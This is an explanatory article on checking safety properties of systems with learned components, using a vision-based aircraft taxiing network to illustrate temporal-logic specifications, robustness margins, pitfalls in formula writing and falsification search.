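# Automated property checking of AI-enabled systems with sampled runs, surrogate models and formal proof

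## The system, the requirement and the behaviour that is checked

Automated property checking means writing down exactly what a system must do and having a program check whether it does. Engineers have used it for decades on microchips, flight software and industrial controllers. It is harder when part of the system is machine-learned, such as a neural network that turns camera images into numbers the rest of the system acts on. Developers train such a network on examples and can measure how it responds to a new image, but they have no specification from which to work out the right response in advance.

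Cars, aircraft and robots with learned parts still have to meet safety and performance requirements. DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, applies only to traditional flight software, and techniques for learned components are still under development (He and Schumann, 2024, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*). Researchers have run systems with learned components many times to look for failures, replaced them with learned approximations that need less computation and checked those, and proved mathematically that no behaviour of a stated model violates a requirement. These approaches support conclusions of very different strength. The example of an aircraft that steers itself down a runway shows most of the differences.

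### The taxiing aircraft

A camera on the aircraft's right wing faces forward. From each image, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline, in degrees). A simple controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

The name TaxiNet covers two quite different networks. Boeing developed the full version as an experimental prototype. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of 24 layers that reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. NASA researchers have studied the full version with SYSAI, a framework that runs a system repeatedly and fits a statistical model to the results. A group at Berkeley has studied it with VerifAI, a testing toolkit.

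Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) at Stanford built the small version in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. They cropped each image, shrank it to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and trained a network with 32 ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. They kept the network small partly so that verification tools could analyse it quickly. A proof about it therefore implies nothing about Boeing's network.

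For the small version, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the complete arithmetic. Write p for the cross-track error, θ for the heading error and φ for the steering angle. The steering law is

φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

where p and θ are the network's estimates. The aircraft's true position and heading then change according to

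p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

Here v is the taxi speed (5 m/s), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m), and Δt is the time step. The steering law needs its angles in degrees. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists the heading error in radians, but if the law used radians, an offset of 5 m would call for a steering angle of 3.7 radians, more than half a turn.

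Suppose the aircraft is 5 m to one side of the centreline and points straight down the runway, and the network estimates both values perfectly. The controller sets φ to −0.74 × 5 = −3.7 degrees. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) specifies motion steps of 0.05 seconds and one controller update per second, so the controller holds this angle for twenty steps. Each step turns the aircraft by about 0.185 degrees. After twenty steps it points 3.7 degrees towards the centreline and has moved 15 cm closer, to 4.85 m. The network then receives a new image, and the law gives −0.74 × 4.85 + 0.44 × 3.7, or about −2.0 degrees. The heading term makes the turn gentler, which keeps the aircraft from swinging across the centreline. If the calculation continues in the same way, the aircraft comes within 1.5 m of the centreline shortly before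 the eighth second.

The network's estimate at one moment affects the camera image at the next. Engineers call this cycle, from camera to network to controller to aircraft and back to camera, a closed loop.

### From requirement to property

A requirement is what people want of the system, in ordinary or engineering language. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports from the Berkeley study that Boeing's main requirement for the full version was that it keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline. That wording leaves a good deal open, including whether an aircraft that starts 8 m off the line has already failed.

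A property is a requirement written precisely enough for a program to decide whether a given behaviour meets it. For starts away from the centreline, Fremont and colleagues required the aircraft to come within 1.5 m of the line within 10 seconds and stay there until the end of the run. A run is one execution of the system, in this case 30 seconds of simulated taxiing from a chosen position, at a chosen time of day and in a chosen type of weather. They wrote the property in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The program checks it against the run's trace, which is the record of the system's signals over time. In the worked example for the small version, the trace would begin with cross-track errors of 5.00 and 4.85 m, and it would meet the 10-second deadline with about two seconds to spare.

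Other groups set different limits. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 8 m and 35 degrees, on their industrial partner's advice. Katz and colleagues used the runway edges, 10 m either side, and added a second property, that the controller guides the aircraft towards the centre. He and Schumann plot success rates against a limit of 40 feet, about 12 m. A run that drifts 5 m off the line and stays there fails Boeing's requirement but passes all the other distance limits, so saying that TaxiNet "works" means little without naming the property.

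How often a system meets a requirement depends on the test conditions as much as on the limit. Fremont and colleagues sampled the time of day uniformly from 6 am to 6 pm, left out rain in two thirds of the runs, and started the aircraft up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. In just over 4,000 such runs, the original network satisfied the property 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. These percentages are specific to that mixture of conditions, since almost every run succeeded in the late morning but the system consistently failed to track the centreline in the early morning.

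The operating distribution is the set of probabilities with which conditions occur in actual use. An airfield where aircraft taxi only in the morning has a different operating distribution from one where they taxi until dusk, so the same software would have a different failure rate at each. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives an idea of how large the effect can be. It sorts positions and headings into a few classes and counts TaxiNet's outputs in each. For bright images from one class, the network put 964 in the right class and 44 in a neighbouring class with a different heading. For dark images from the same class, the counts were 499 and 621.

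### Accurate estimates and a safe aircraft

Testing the network alone, on many images with known positions, does not show whether the aircraft is safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues give average errors of 1.185 m and 7.86 degrees for the full network, but these averages are not enough to determine whether the aircraft stays within 1.5 m of the line, or even on the runway.

The small version's equations show why. Two networks can have the same average error on single images but steer the aircraft differently. Suppose the first always reads the cross-track error 2 m too high and gets the heading right. The controller steers until the estimate is zero, so the aircraft settles 2 m to one side of the centreline and stays there, breaching a 1.5 m limit. The second network is also wrong by 2 m every time, but alternates between too high and too low. Each steering correction undoes most of the one before,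 so an aircraft that starts on the centreline stays within 20 cm of it.

In NASA's case study, He and Schumann compared two networks for the full system. One performed well overall but had a small bias when the aircraft was on the negative side of the centreline. The other did better on that side but had large errors at larger positive distances. Both steered satisfactorily in the closed loop, which He and Schumann attribute to the robustness of the controller. They don't quantify "satisfactorily", and those runs varied only the starting distance from the centreline. When they simulated dirt on the camera lens, the network that was better overall failed for certain positions of the dirt, to which the other was less sensitive.

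The controller's tolerance for the network's errors has limits. Fremont and colleagues found runs that failed and repeated them with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. None of the repeated runs failed. The controller was good enough for the task, but it could not compensate for the network's errors in the original runs.

Where an error occurs also matters. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) uses the same steering gains with a network that reads the full 360 by 200 colour image, and computes the starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway. It then repeats the analysis for a hypothetical network that makes no errors. Some starting states were unsafe even with perfect estimates, but the real network added more, particularly near the runway's edges. When the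 aircraft is close to the edge with its nose pointing outwards, the camera captures only a small part of the runway, so the estimates are worst where there is least room to recover.

A failure can also come from a sequence of errors. Julian and colleagues first ran 400 random simulations of the small version. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline and never more than 1.02 m. They then searched for small changes to the images that would drive it off course, with no pixel changed by more than 0.035 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Changes that pushed the aircraft steadily to one side were not enough to do this, but changes that turned it right and then sharply left took it more than 10 m from the centreline. Existing tools can certify how far a network's output moves when one image changes slightly, but such a certificate covers a single moment, and this failure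 took 21 moments. An optimiser chose these changes, so they are not an estimate of what a real runway would produce. When Julian and colleagues sampled changes of the same strength at random instead, the aircraft never went more than 5 m from the centreline.

### What a check examines, and what it can conclude

To verify ordinary software, an engineer states the permitted inputs, such as speeds between 0 and 100, and proves that the output is acceptable for all of them. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) argue in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that methods which work for traditional controllers often fall short for AI-driven ones. When the whole loop has to be checked and it includes a camera, stating the permitted inputs is already a problem. The engineer would have to "define all images in pixel space that look like a runway",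 as Katz and colleagues put it, and nobody knows how to do that. Even at 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has 309 digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera will ever deliver, and a proof that had to cover them all would fail for reasons irrelevant to flying.

Many researchers have settled for asking what happens when every pixel value in a known image changes by a small amount, because they can define that question. This leaves out skid marks and changes in lighting, which alter many pixel values by a large amount. Checking the whole loop requires a source of images, and the choice of source determines what is being checked.

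The real aircraft matters most, but none of these studies included runs on one; Julian and colleagues left that to future work. Most of the runs described so far took place in X-Plane, a flight simulator. A simulator is a hand-built program that imitates the system's physical surroundings, and X-Plane both draws the camera's view and computes the aircraft's motion. It is slow for this purpose, since a run down the whole runway took about three minutes in He and Schumann's study.

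A surrogate is a model that replaces the system or a part of it, takes less computation, and is usually learned from runs. Katz and colleagues trained a network to produce a plausible runway image of 8 by 16 pixels for any given position and heading. Two further inputs account for other variation in the images.

A mathematical model consists of equations or probabilities that a proof can cover completely. The two motion equations are such a model of the aircraft. For the full version, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of how often the network mistakes one class of position or heading for another. The loop then becomes a Markov chain, a model that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. This model is valid only if the images in operation follow the same distribution as the 11,108 images used to build the table. Checks often combine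 these elements. For example, the proof by Katz and colleagues covers a learned image generator, the actual small control network and the two motion equations together.

Whatever the object, a check can have one of three verdicts. It may find a violation. A single counterexample, a concrete run that breaks the property, shows that the object can fail. It may find no violation in a sample of runs, as in the first 400 simulations by Julian and colleagues. That supports a claim about how rare failures are under the conditions sampled, but does not show what would happen in untried runs. Or it may prove that no violation is possible in the model, by covering every behaviour the model has. An attempted proof can also end without a verdict. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, and their method could not guarantee safety for some of them, where the aircraft was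 near the runway's edge and pointing outwards.

Each verdict applies only to what was examined. In the most recent work on the small version, Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the surrogate system and that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to the camera it replaces. In the two Stanford studies of the small network, Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a wide range of starting states, although Julian and colleagues had already steered it off the runway from a start near the centre. The results are compatible because the proof covers the images that the learned generator can produce, while the failing runs used images with added pixel noise. The two studies also used different steering gains. Katz and colleagues left the combination of generated images and pixel noise to later work.

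## Turning requirements into properties a program can check

Before a program can check "keep to the centreline", someone has to decide which signal to measure, what limit to put on it and how long the limit applies. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković published in 2004, is a formal language for writing down these decisions. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that STL extends an older logic for sequences of discrete steps so that formulas can describe continuous signals and set explicit time limits. Fremont and colleagues wrote Boeing's requirement in Metric Temporal Logic, a close relative of STL, and the rules below also apply to their formulas.

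### Always, eventually and until

The smallest formula compares a signal with a number, as in |p| ≤ 1.5, where p is the cross-track error in metres and the bars remove its sign. "Not", "and", "or" and "implies" combine formulas in the usual way. Three more operators deal with time. Each takes an interval [a,b], counted from the moment t at which the program evaluates the formula:

- always[a,b] φ is true at t if φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b.
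- eventually[a,b] φ is true at t if φ is true at some moment from t + a to t + b.
- φ until[a,b] ψ is true at t if ψ is true at some moment from t + a to t + b, and φ is true from t up to that moment.

A temporal operator without an interval covers the rest of the run. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) treats only "until" as basic and derives the other temporal operators from it in the standard way. "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "not φ" never happens.

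Operators can be nested, and their order matters. In this notation, the property that Fremont and colleagues used for starts away from the centreline is eventually[0,10] always (|p| ≤ 1.5), which requires the aircraft to get close to the line within 10 seconds and then stay close. Swapping the operators gives a formula that requires only that, after every moment, the aircraft is close to the line at some point in the next 10 seconds. An aircraft that weaves across the runway for the whole run can satisfy that.

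Fremont and colleagues print the limit as CTE ≤ 1.5, without the absolute-value bars. If CTE is signed, as it is in the steering law of the small version, an aircraft 5 m off on the negative side has a CTE of −5 and passes the check. Their program presumably uses the distance, but someone who copied the printed formula into another tool could check only one side of the runway.

### The margin

A true-or-false verdict treats a run that peaks at 1.49 m like one that never leaves the centreline. The margin, which the literature calls robustness, is a number that separates them. It is positive when the trace satisfies the property with room to spare and negative when the trace violates it. A program computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

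| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| v ≥ c | v − c |
| v ≤ c | c − v |
| not φ | the margin of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| always[a,b] φ | the smallest margin of φ in the interval |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the largest margin of φ in the interval |

*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists the first five rules. The last two follow from them, because "always" is an "and" over all the moments in the interval and "eventually" is an "or". For "until", the program takes each moment in the interval and finds the smaller of ψ's margin at that moment and φ's smallest margin before it. The result is the largest of these values.

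The property always (|p| ≤ 1.5) requires the offset p to stay within 1.5 m at every moment. On a trace with offsets of 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.1 m, the margins are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 m, and the smallest, 0.1 m, is the margin of the trace. Any other trace whose offsets differ from these by less than 0.1 m at each moment also satisfies the property. If the third offset had been 1.7 m, the margin of the trace would have been −0.2 m, even though the other three offsets are within the limit.

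The calculation covers only the recorded moments. Suppose the four values are one second apart. An aircraft travelling at 5 m/s with a heading error of 6.5 degrees moves sideways at 0.57 m/s, so it could have swung out to 1.58 m and back between the second and third samples. Supporting a claim about the whole second requires sampling more often or subtracting an allowance from the margin.

The run from the small version's equations in the previous section can illustrate an "eventually" property. The offsets at whole seconds are 5.00, 4.85, 4.44, 3.92, 3.35, 2.80, 2.29, 1.84, 1.45, 1.13 and 0.87 m, and the offset stays below 0.87 m after that. The property is eventually[0,10] always (|p| ≤ 1.5). For each possible arrival time, the program computes the inner margin, which is the worst value of 1.5 − |p| from then to the end of the run. This is −3.5 m for arrival at 0 seconds, 0.05 m at 8 seconds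 and 0.63 m at 10 seconds. The property's margin is the largest inner margin over all possible arrival times, which is 0.63 m.

That number is in metres and does not measure how much time was left. A separate quantity, temporal robustness, measures how much delay a trace could tolerate. Mixed units are also a problem. With the limits of 8 m and 35 degrees that Păsăreanu and colleagues used, an aircraft at 7 m and 30 degrees has margins of 1 m and 5 degrees, and the "and" rule takes the smaller number as if both had the same unit. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.125 and 0.143, which can at least be compared, but the engineer still has to choose the scale.

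A margin of exactly zero doesn't show whether a formula is true or false. At a speed of exactly 5 m/s, the formulas v ≤ 5 and v < 5 both have margin zero, but the first is true and the second is false. This could easily happen, since 5 m/s is the constant taxi speed in the small version's equations. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a library with a Python interface that computes margins for STL formulas.

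### Safety and performance

A single run that reaches 1.7 m refutes always (|p| ≤ 1.5) as soon as the aircraft crosses the limit. Properties that a single finite run can violate in this way are safety properties. An "eventually" with a deadline is also a safety property, because the run has failed if the aircraft hasn't arrived by the deadline. No finite run can refute an "eventually" without a deadline, since the aircraft might still arrive later. A program needs only the trace and the formula to check a safety property on a run.

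A performance requirement concerns many runs together, so a single run cannot confirm or refute a requirement such as "The aircraft meets the 10-second deadline in 95% of runs". The checker needs a set of runs, a stated operating distribution, and a statistical method for inferring the general rate from the observed runs. Proving such a requirement needs a probabilistic model, such as the Markov chain that Păsăreanu and colleagues built.

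The threshold in a formula can greatly change the success rate, so a rate of 100% may mean only that the threshold was loose. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, varied an aircraft's starting position and heading and counted a run as successful if the cross-track error stayed below a threshold. At 30 feet almost no runs succeeded. At 40 feet about half did, mostly those that started to the left of the centreline, and at 50 feet all of them did. They point out that a large threshold also passes runs in which the aircraft veers off the runway.

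Averages can hide rare disasters. Suppose two controllers are each tested on 1,000 runs, and the largest offset in each run is recorded. The first controller reaches 0.3 m in 999 runs and 30 m in the last. The second reaches 0.5 m every time. The first has the better average, 0.33 m against 0.5 m, and the better 99% quantile (the value that 99% of runs do not exceed), 0.3 m against 0.5 m. Tail risk, the average over the worst runs, reverses the order. Over the worst 1% of runs, it is 3.27 m for the first controller and 0.5 m for the second. But tail risk reveals the difference only if the sample includes the bad run, and estimating it takes many more runs than estimating an average.

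Something similar happened when Fremont and colleagues retrained the full TaxiNet network in two ways. One version met the 10-second property in 82% of about 4,000 runs and the other in 83%, but the first left the runway in 3.9% of runs and the second in 0.6%. The success rate doesn't show this difference because a run that settles at 1.6 m and a run that leaves the runway each count as one failure. The team found it because they also counted runway departures, which amounts to checking a second property with a wider limit.

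### An alarm that sounds at nine degrees

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat any violation of the stated specification as a failure. A mistake in the formula therefore becomes a mistake in every result that depends on it. He and colleagues supply an instructive case. They want an alarm for the full TaxiNet system if a large heading error persists for more than 10 seconds, and they print this formula, with θ for the heading error:

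always ( |θ| > 10° until[0 s, 9 s] |θ| ≤ 8° )

The alarm sounds when the formula is false. The difference between 10 seconds and 9 is probably deliberate, because at one sample per second the interval from 0 to 9 contains ten samples.

Suppose the aircraft holds a steady heading error of 9 degrees. The formula requires the error to reach 8 degrees or less within 9 seconds and to stay above 10 degrees until then. An error of 9 degrees meets neither condition, so the formula fails immediately and the alarm sounds, although the error has not lasted 10 seconds and is below the formula's 10-degree threshold for a large error.

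The fault is worse for a heading that changes continuously. The error cannot fall from above 10 degrees to 8 without passing through the values in between, and the formula is false whenever the error is there. The formula is therefore true only if the error never exceeds 8 degrees, and the 9 seconds have no effect. In a sampled signal, the error can skip those values between one sample and the next. He and colleagues write that their monitor, a program called R2U2 that checks formulas while the system operates, typically runs once or ten times a second. Whether a recovering aircraft sets off the alarm would then depend partly on the sampling rate.

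Monitors may define "until" differently, so the definition is worth looking up. In *Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic*, a page of R2U2's current documentation, ψ must be true at some step i between a and b, and φ must be true at every step from a up to but not including i. Here a is 0, so the alarm still sounds at 9 degrees.

Other published definitions give different results. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* requires φ to hold at the final moment too. The heading error would then have to be above 10 degrees and at most 8 degrees at once, so the formula would be false on every trace, even that of an aircraft pointing exactly down the runway. *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) describes a variant that requires φ only from the lower bound a, whereas the standard operator requires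 it from the initial instant. The two definitions are equivalent when a is 0. With "brakes on until[5,10] clearance", however, only the variant allows the brakes to be off for the first five seconds.

An older formula of the same shape works properly. In *R2U2*, Rozier and Schumann (2017) require that a battery never deliver more than 50 amperes for more than 30 consecutive seconds. They write this as "above 50 until[0 s, 29 s] at or below 50" inside an "always". The current always satisfies exactly one of the two conditions, so the "until" reduces to "eventually[0 s, 29 s] at or below 50". The heading formula looks like this pattern with two thresholds instead of one, perhaps to keep an error hovering around 10 degrees from switching the alarm on and off.

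A formula with a trigger and a response closes the gap:

always ( |θ| > 10° implies eventually[0 s, 9 s] |θ| ≤ 8° )

It imposes nothing while the error is between 8 and 10 degrees, unless the error was above 10 shortly before. A simpler reading of the English sentence uses one threshold: always eventually[0 s, 9 s] (|θ| ≤ 10°). The three formulas disagree on quite ordinary traces, here sampled once a second:

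| Heading error | Printed "until" | Trigger and response | One threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 9° | false | true | true |
| 12°, then 9°, then 7° for the rest | false | true | true |
| 12° for three samples, then 7° for the rest | true | true | true |
| 12° once, then 9° for the rest | false | false | true |
| 12° for fifteen samples, then 7° for the rest | false | false | false |

The fourth row requires a judgment from the engineers, who have to decide whether an error that has shrunk from 12 degrees to 9 still counts as a large error that persists. Neither replacement would catch an aircraft that repeatedly spends nine samples at 12 degrees and one at 7, even though it is badly off course nine tenths of the time. He and colleagues suggest summing a signal over time to detect biases, and a limit on such a sum could rule out this behavior.

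### Properties that hold because nothing happened

A property of the form "if the trigger occurs, the response follows" is true whenever the trigger does not occur. He et al. require the wheel speed to be at least 0 and below 5 m/s whenever the taxiing system is on and the aircraft is in taxi mode. This condition is sensible because the limit should not apply during take-off, but it also means that every trace recorded with the system off satisfies the property. Likewise, Rozier and Schumann's rule that a drone must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command is true of any set of runs in which nobody gives the command.

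A property that requires a response to a trigger holds automatically in runs where the trigger never occurs, and these passes can inflate the success rate. If the trigger occurs in 20 of 1,000 runs and the response fails in 5 of those 20, the property holds in 99.5% of all runs but in only 75% of the runs with the trigger. The remedy is to count the runs with the trigger and report their success rate separately. If the count is zero, the check has produced no evidence about the response.

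The margin does not show this. "A implies B" means "not A, or B", so its margin is the larger of the margins of "not A" and "B". At a steady heading error of 9 degrees, the trigger-and-response formula has a margin of 1 degree, which is the distance to the trigger. The response itself has a margin of −1 degree, because the error never comes down to 8. RTAMT supports a variant of STL that distinguishes a system's inputs from its outputs, which helps when the trigger is an input and the response is an output.

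A recording that stops too early can also decide the result. R2U2 treats an "always" as true if its interval begins after the trace ends, and an "eventually" as false in that case. A 30-second run therefore satisfies any "always" requirement that starts to apply at 40 seconds. In a performance property from He et al., the aircraft should be near the end of the runway at some moment between the fourth and fifth minute. An aircraft that gets there in three minutes fails if the recording stops then.

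Still, conditions are often unavoidable. Toyota Research Institute of North America argues in a set of slides that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement for a self-driving car, because another driver may be trying to cause a crash. A useful requirement needs an "unless", and each "unless" adds a class of runs that pass automatically. If the exception reads "unless another vehicle comes within 5 m", a self-driving car that tailgates another vehicle and then hits it still passes.

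### Properties that compare runs

Checking the requirement "If the fog thickens, the car must not speed up" takes two runs, because it concerns what the same car would have done in thinner fog. A single run isn't enough, since a car may properly accelerate in thickening fog because it has just left a village. For every pair of runs that are identical except for the fog, the car's speed in the thicker fog must be no higher than in the thinner fog.

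No single trace can violate this property, so the checker has to run the system twice under controlled conditions. This is easy in a simulator and close to impossible on a road. Any random events in the simulation must be the same in both runs. The formula must also specify where to compare the speeds. After the first few seconds the slower car is further back, so comparing at equal times may match one car on a bend with the other on a straight. Comparing at equal positions along the road avoids that.

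Properties of several runs are called hyperproperties, or k-safety properties when a violation consists of k runs. *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025) presents NOMOS, a language for writing these properties, and a program that searches for violations. The program found violations in models for tabular data, images, text sentiment and speech. Enişer later extended NOMOS to models that translate computer code and wrote 38 properties for them. One requires that renaming a function's parameter before translation not change the number of parameters in the translated function. Researchers have also combined hyperproperties with STL, and *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) does so for planning.

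Properties that compare a network's outputs on related inputs are useful in machine learning because checking them doesn't require knowing the right answer. For TaxiNet, one could require that a bright and a dark image from the same position give estimates within 0.5 m of each other, and check this without measuring the position. The network would probably fail this check often, since its outputs shift greatly between bright and dark images, as described in the previous section. Passing would be weak evidence, because a network that ignores the image and always reports an offset of zero would also pass.

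Enişer also uses comparisons for the "unless" problem. Heavy traffic can make a collision unavoidable, so a crash in testing is a fault in the learned driving policy, the rule that picks the next action, only if an ideal policy could have avoided it from the same starting point. Nobody has the ideal policy, so the test compares related situations. If the policy gets through a difficult situation but crashes in an easier version, such as one with fewer cars, that crash was avoidable.

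### Requirements without an agreed formula

The requirement "the system recognises a pedestrian" is hard to turn into a property a program can check. A formula could require the system to report a pedestrian within half a second whenever one is within 30 m and in view. The time and distance are easy to write down, but "a pedestrian is in view" is a judgement about images, and engineers train a network for the task because they cannot write that judgement as a rule. Enişer observes that researchers have mostly dealt with specific properties such as robustness and fairness, and that general correctness remains hard to specify.

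A simulator partly solves this problem because its software sets the position of every figure in the scene, so the formula has a definite truth value on every run. People still have to decide whether the formula should cover a person seen only from the knees down, someone pushing a bicycle or a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. Otherwise, what it covers will depend on the simulator's catalogue of figures. Outside a simulator, developers usually use a set of images labelled by people instead, and the requirement becomes a success rate on that set.

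It is often better to write the property about the whole system's behaviour. "The car stops at least 2 m short of any person in its lane" can be checked using positions and speeds, without defining what recognition means inside the network. Boeing's 1.5 m requirement similarly limits where the aircraft goes without referring to images. However, a violation of such a property does not identify the faulty part.

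### From sentences to formulas

Engineers can sometimes read a limit off the design. For example, a conventional controller may contain a block that caps steering commands at a maximum, and the property follows directly from that block. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, compared 31 traditional and 31 AI-enabled controllers and found that such blocks largely disappear from the AI-enabled ones. The limits may have played a part in training, but engineers cannot trace them in the finished design. They then have to recover the limits from requirements documents written in ordinary language.

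NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) has engineers write each requirement in a fixed pattern that states the condition, the component, the time limit and the required action. The tool then generates the temporal formula from the completed pattern. The heading rule would read roughly "whenever the heading error exceeds 10 degrees, the taxiing system shall within 9 seconds bring it to 8 degrees or less". The pattern leads naturally to the trigger-and-response formula, and the engineer never has to write an "until". Someone still has to choose the thresholds and decide whether 9 degrees is still a large error.

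Translators that accept free text have to deal with ambiguity. For example, "Within 10 seconds the aircraft must be within 1.5 m of the centreline and within 2 degrees of its direction" can be translated as eventually[0,10] (|p| ≤ 1.5 and |θ| ≤ 2°), which requires the aircraft to meet both limits at the same moment. Another translation applies "eventually" to each limit separately. The run computed earlier satisfies only the separate version. The aircraft meets the heading limit at the start, when its heading error is zero, and the distance limit at 8 seconds. But when it gets that close to the centreline, its heading is still 4 degrees off, and at 10 seconds it is 2.7 degrees off, so it doesn't meet both limits together in time.

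Most readers would choose the joint version here, but other sentences are less clear, and when a translator returns a single formula, the reader can't see that there was a choice. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) aims to preserve the ambiguity in the translation. That seems the right aim for safety work, because the person who wrote the requirement is the one who can say which reading they meant.

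The error rate of such a translator, including one built on a language model, depends heavily on how evaluators count errors. If they compare formulas as text, they will mark "eventually[0 s, 29 s] at or below 50" as wrong when the reference answer is Rozier and Schumann's "until" version, although the two have the same meaning under R2U2's definitions. Comparing meanings avoids this problem but still counts a harmless error the same as a dangerous one. A low error rate over thousands of sentences also doesn't show whether the formula for this aircraft is correct, so someone has to check the formula itself.

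R2U2's documentation recommends several ways to do that, including working through truth tables, drawing the formula as a state machine, and running a satisfiability check, which determines whether any trace could make the formula true. The satisfiability check would expose the problem with the heading formula under the definition that makes it false on every trace. Under R2U2's own definition, the formula would pass the check because a perfectly straight run makes it true. Trying the formula on a few short traces with known answers, including one at 9 degrees, would have quickly revealed the problem.

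## Searching for a violation

Once a property has a margin, a program can search automatically for a counterexample, which is called falsification. The program chooses conditions, runs the system, computes the margin of the trace and uses it to choose the next conditions. It stops when it finds a negative margin or uses up its allowance of runs or time. It needs access only to the system's inputs and the resulting signals.

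### Following the margin down

Many tools use simulated annealing, an optimisation method that mostly moves towards better results but sometimes accepts a worse one. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. Pick conditions at random from the permitted ranges, run the system and compute the margin.
2. Change the conditions slightly and run the system again.
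3. If the new margin is negative, stop and report the conditions.
4. If the new margin is lower than the old one, continue from the new conditions. If it is higher by an amount Δ, continue from the new conditions with probability e^(−Δ/T), and otherwise return to the old ones.
5. Reduce T and go back to step 2. After a fixed number of changes, start again from a new random point.

T is called the temperature. If a change raises the margin by 0.1 m, the program accepts it with a probability of 37% when T is 0.1, but less than 1% when T is 0.02. Accepting such changes early in the search lets the program leave a spot where every small change raises the margin.

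Suppose a car must stay within 2 m of the middle of the road, and its largest distances from the middle in three runs are 0.8, 1.4 and 1.9 m. All three runs pass, so a program that records only passes and failures cannot rank them and can only guess at new runs until one fails. A program that also records the margins, which are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.1 m, can continue from the third run because it came closest to failing.

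### Where the margin misleads

The margin helps the optimiser only if it changes when the conditions change. One requirement in the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, is that a car's automatic transmission stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Because "in first gear" is either true or false, a run in which the transmission stays there for 2.6 seconds gets the same margin as one in which it stays for 20, although the first is much closer to a violation. The margin therefore can't guide the optimiser from the second run towards the first.

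One remedy is to write a score by hand. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes ATheNA, a tool that averages the margin with a score designed by an engineer. For the first-gear requirement and the matching one for fourth gear, its team gave the margin a weight of zero. The hand-written score can mislead too. When teams could choose the shape of the input signals, ATheNA found no violation of the fourth-gear requirement in ten attempts, while purely random sampling succeeded in three of ten.

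Another problem is that when a requirement combines signals on different scales, the larger numbers can hide changes in the smaller ones. A second transmission requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. By the rules for "implies", the margin is the larger of the peak engine speed minus 3,000 and 35 minus the peak car speed. If the engine peaks at 3,400 and the car at 30, the margin is the larger of 400 and 5, which is 400. Raising the car's speed to 34 brings the run closer to a violation but leaves the margin at 400. ForeSee, another tool in the competition, avoids comparing the two numbers by searching on one part of the formula at a time. On three requirements of this form, it needed 108, 252 and 149 simulations on average, while random sampling needed 157, 472 and 327.

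Mixed units in an "and" also affect the search, because the optimiser tries to reduce whichever margin is smaller. Shi and colleagues test a self-driving car that must keep its heading within 90 degrees of the road's direction and its distance from the centreline below 2 m. At a heading of 10 degrees and a distance of 0.5 m, the margins are 80 and 1.5, so the optimiser tries to reduce the distance margin. In radians the heading margin is only 1.40, so it tries to reduce that one instead. In 50 searches, the tool PSY-TaLiRo found violations of the heading limits but none of the distance limits. A program working in radians would tend to produce that result, although Shi and colleagues print the limit in degrees.

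### The search on Boeing's network

Fremont and colleagues ran their search on Boeing's full TaxiNet in X-Plane, mostly with the property described earlier, eventually[0,10] always (|p| ≤ 1.5).

They varied six conditions: sideways position, distance along the runway (up to 2,000 m), heading, cloud type (six options), amount of rain and time of day. They described the ranges and probabilities in Scenic, a programming language for scenes with random elements. The aircraft could reach the centreline within 10 seconds from every permitted start, so an impossible starting position could not explain a violation.

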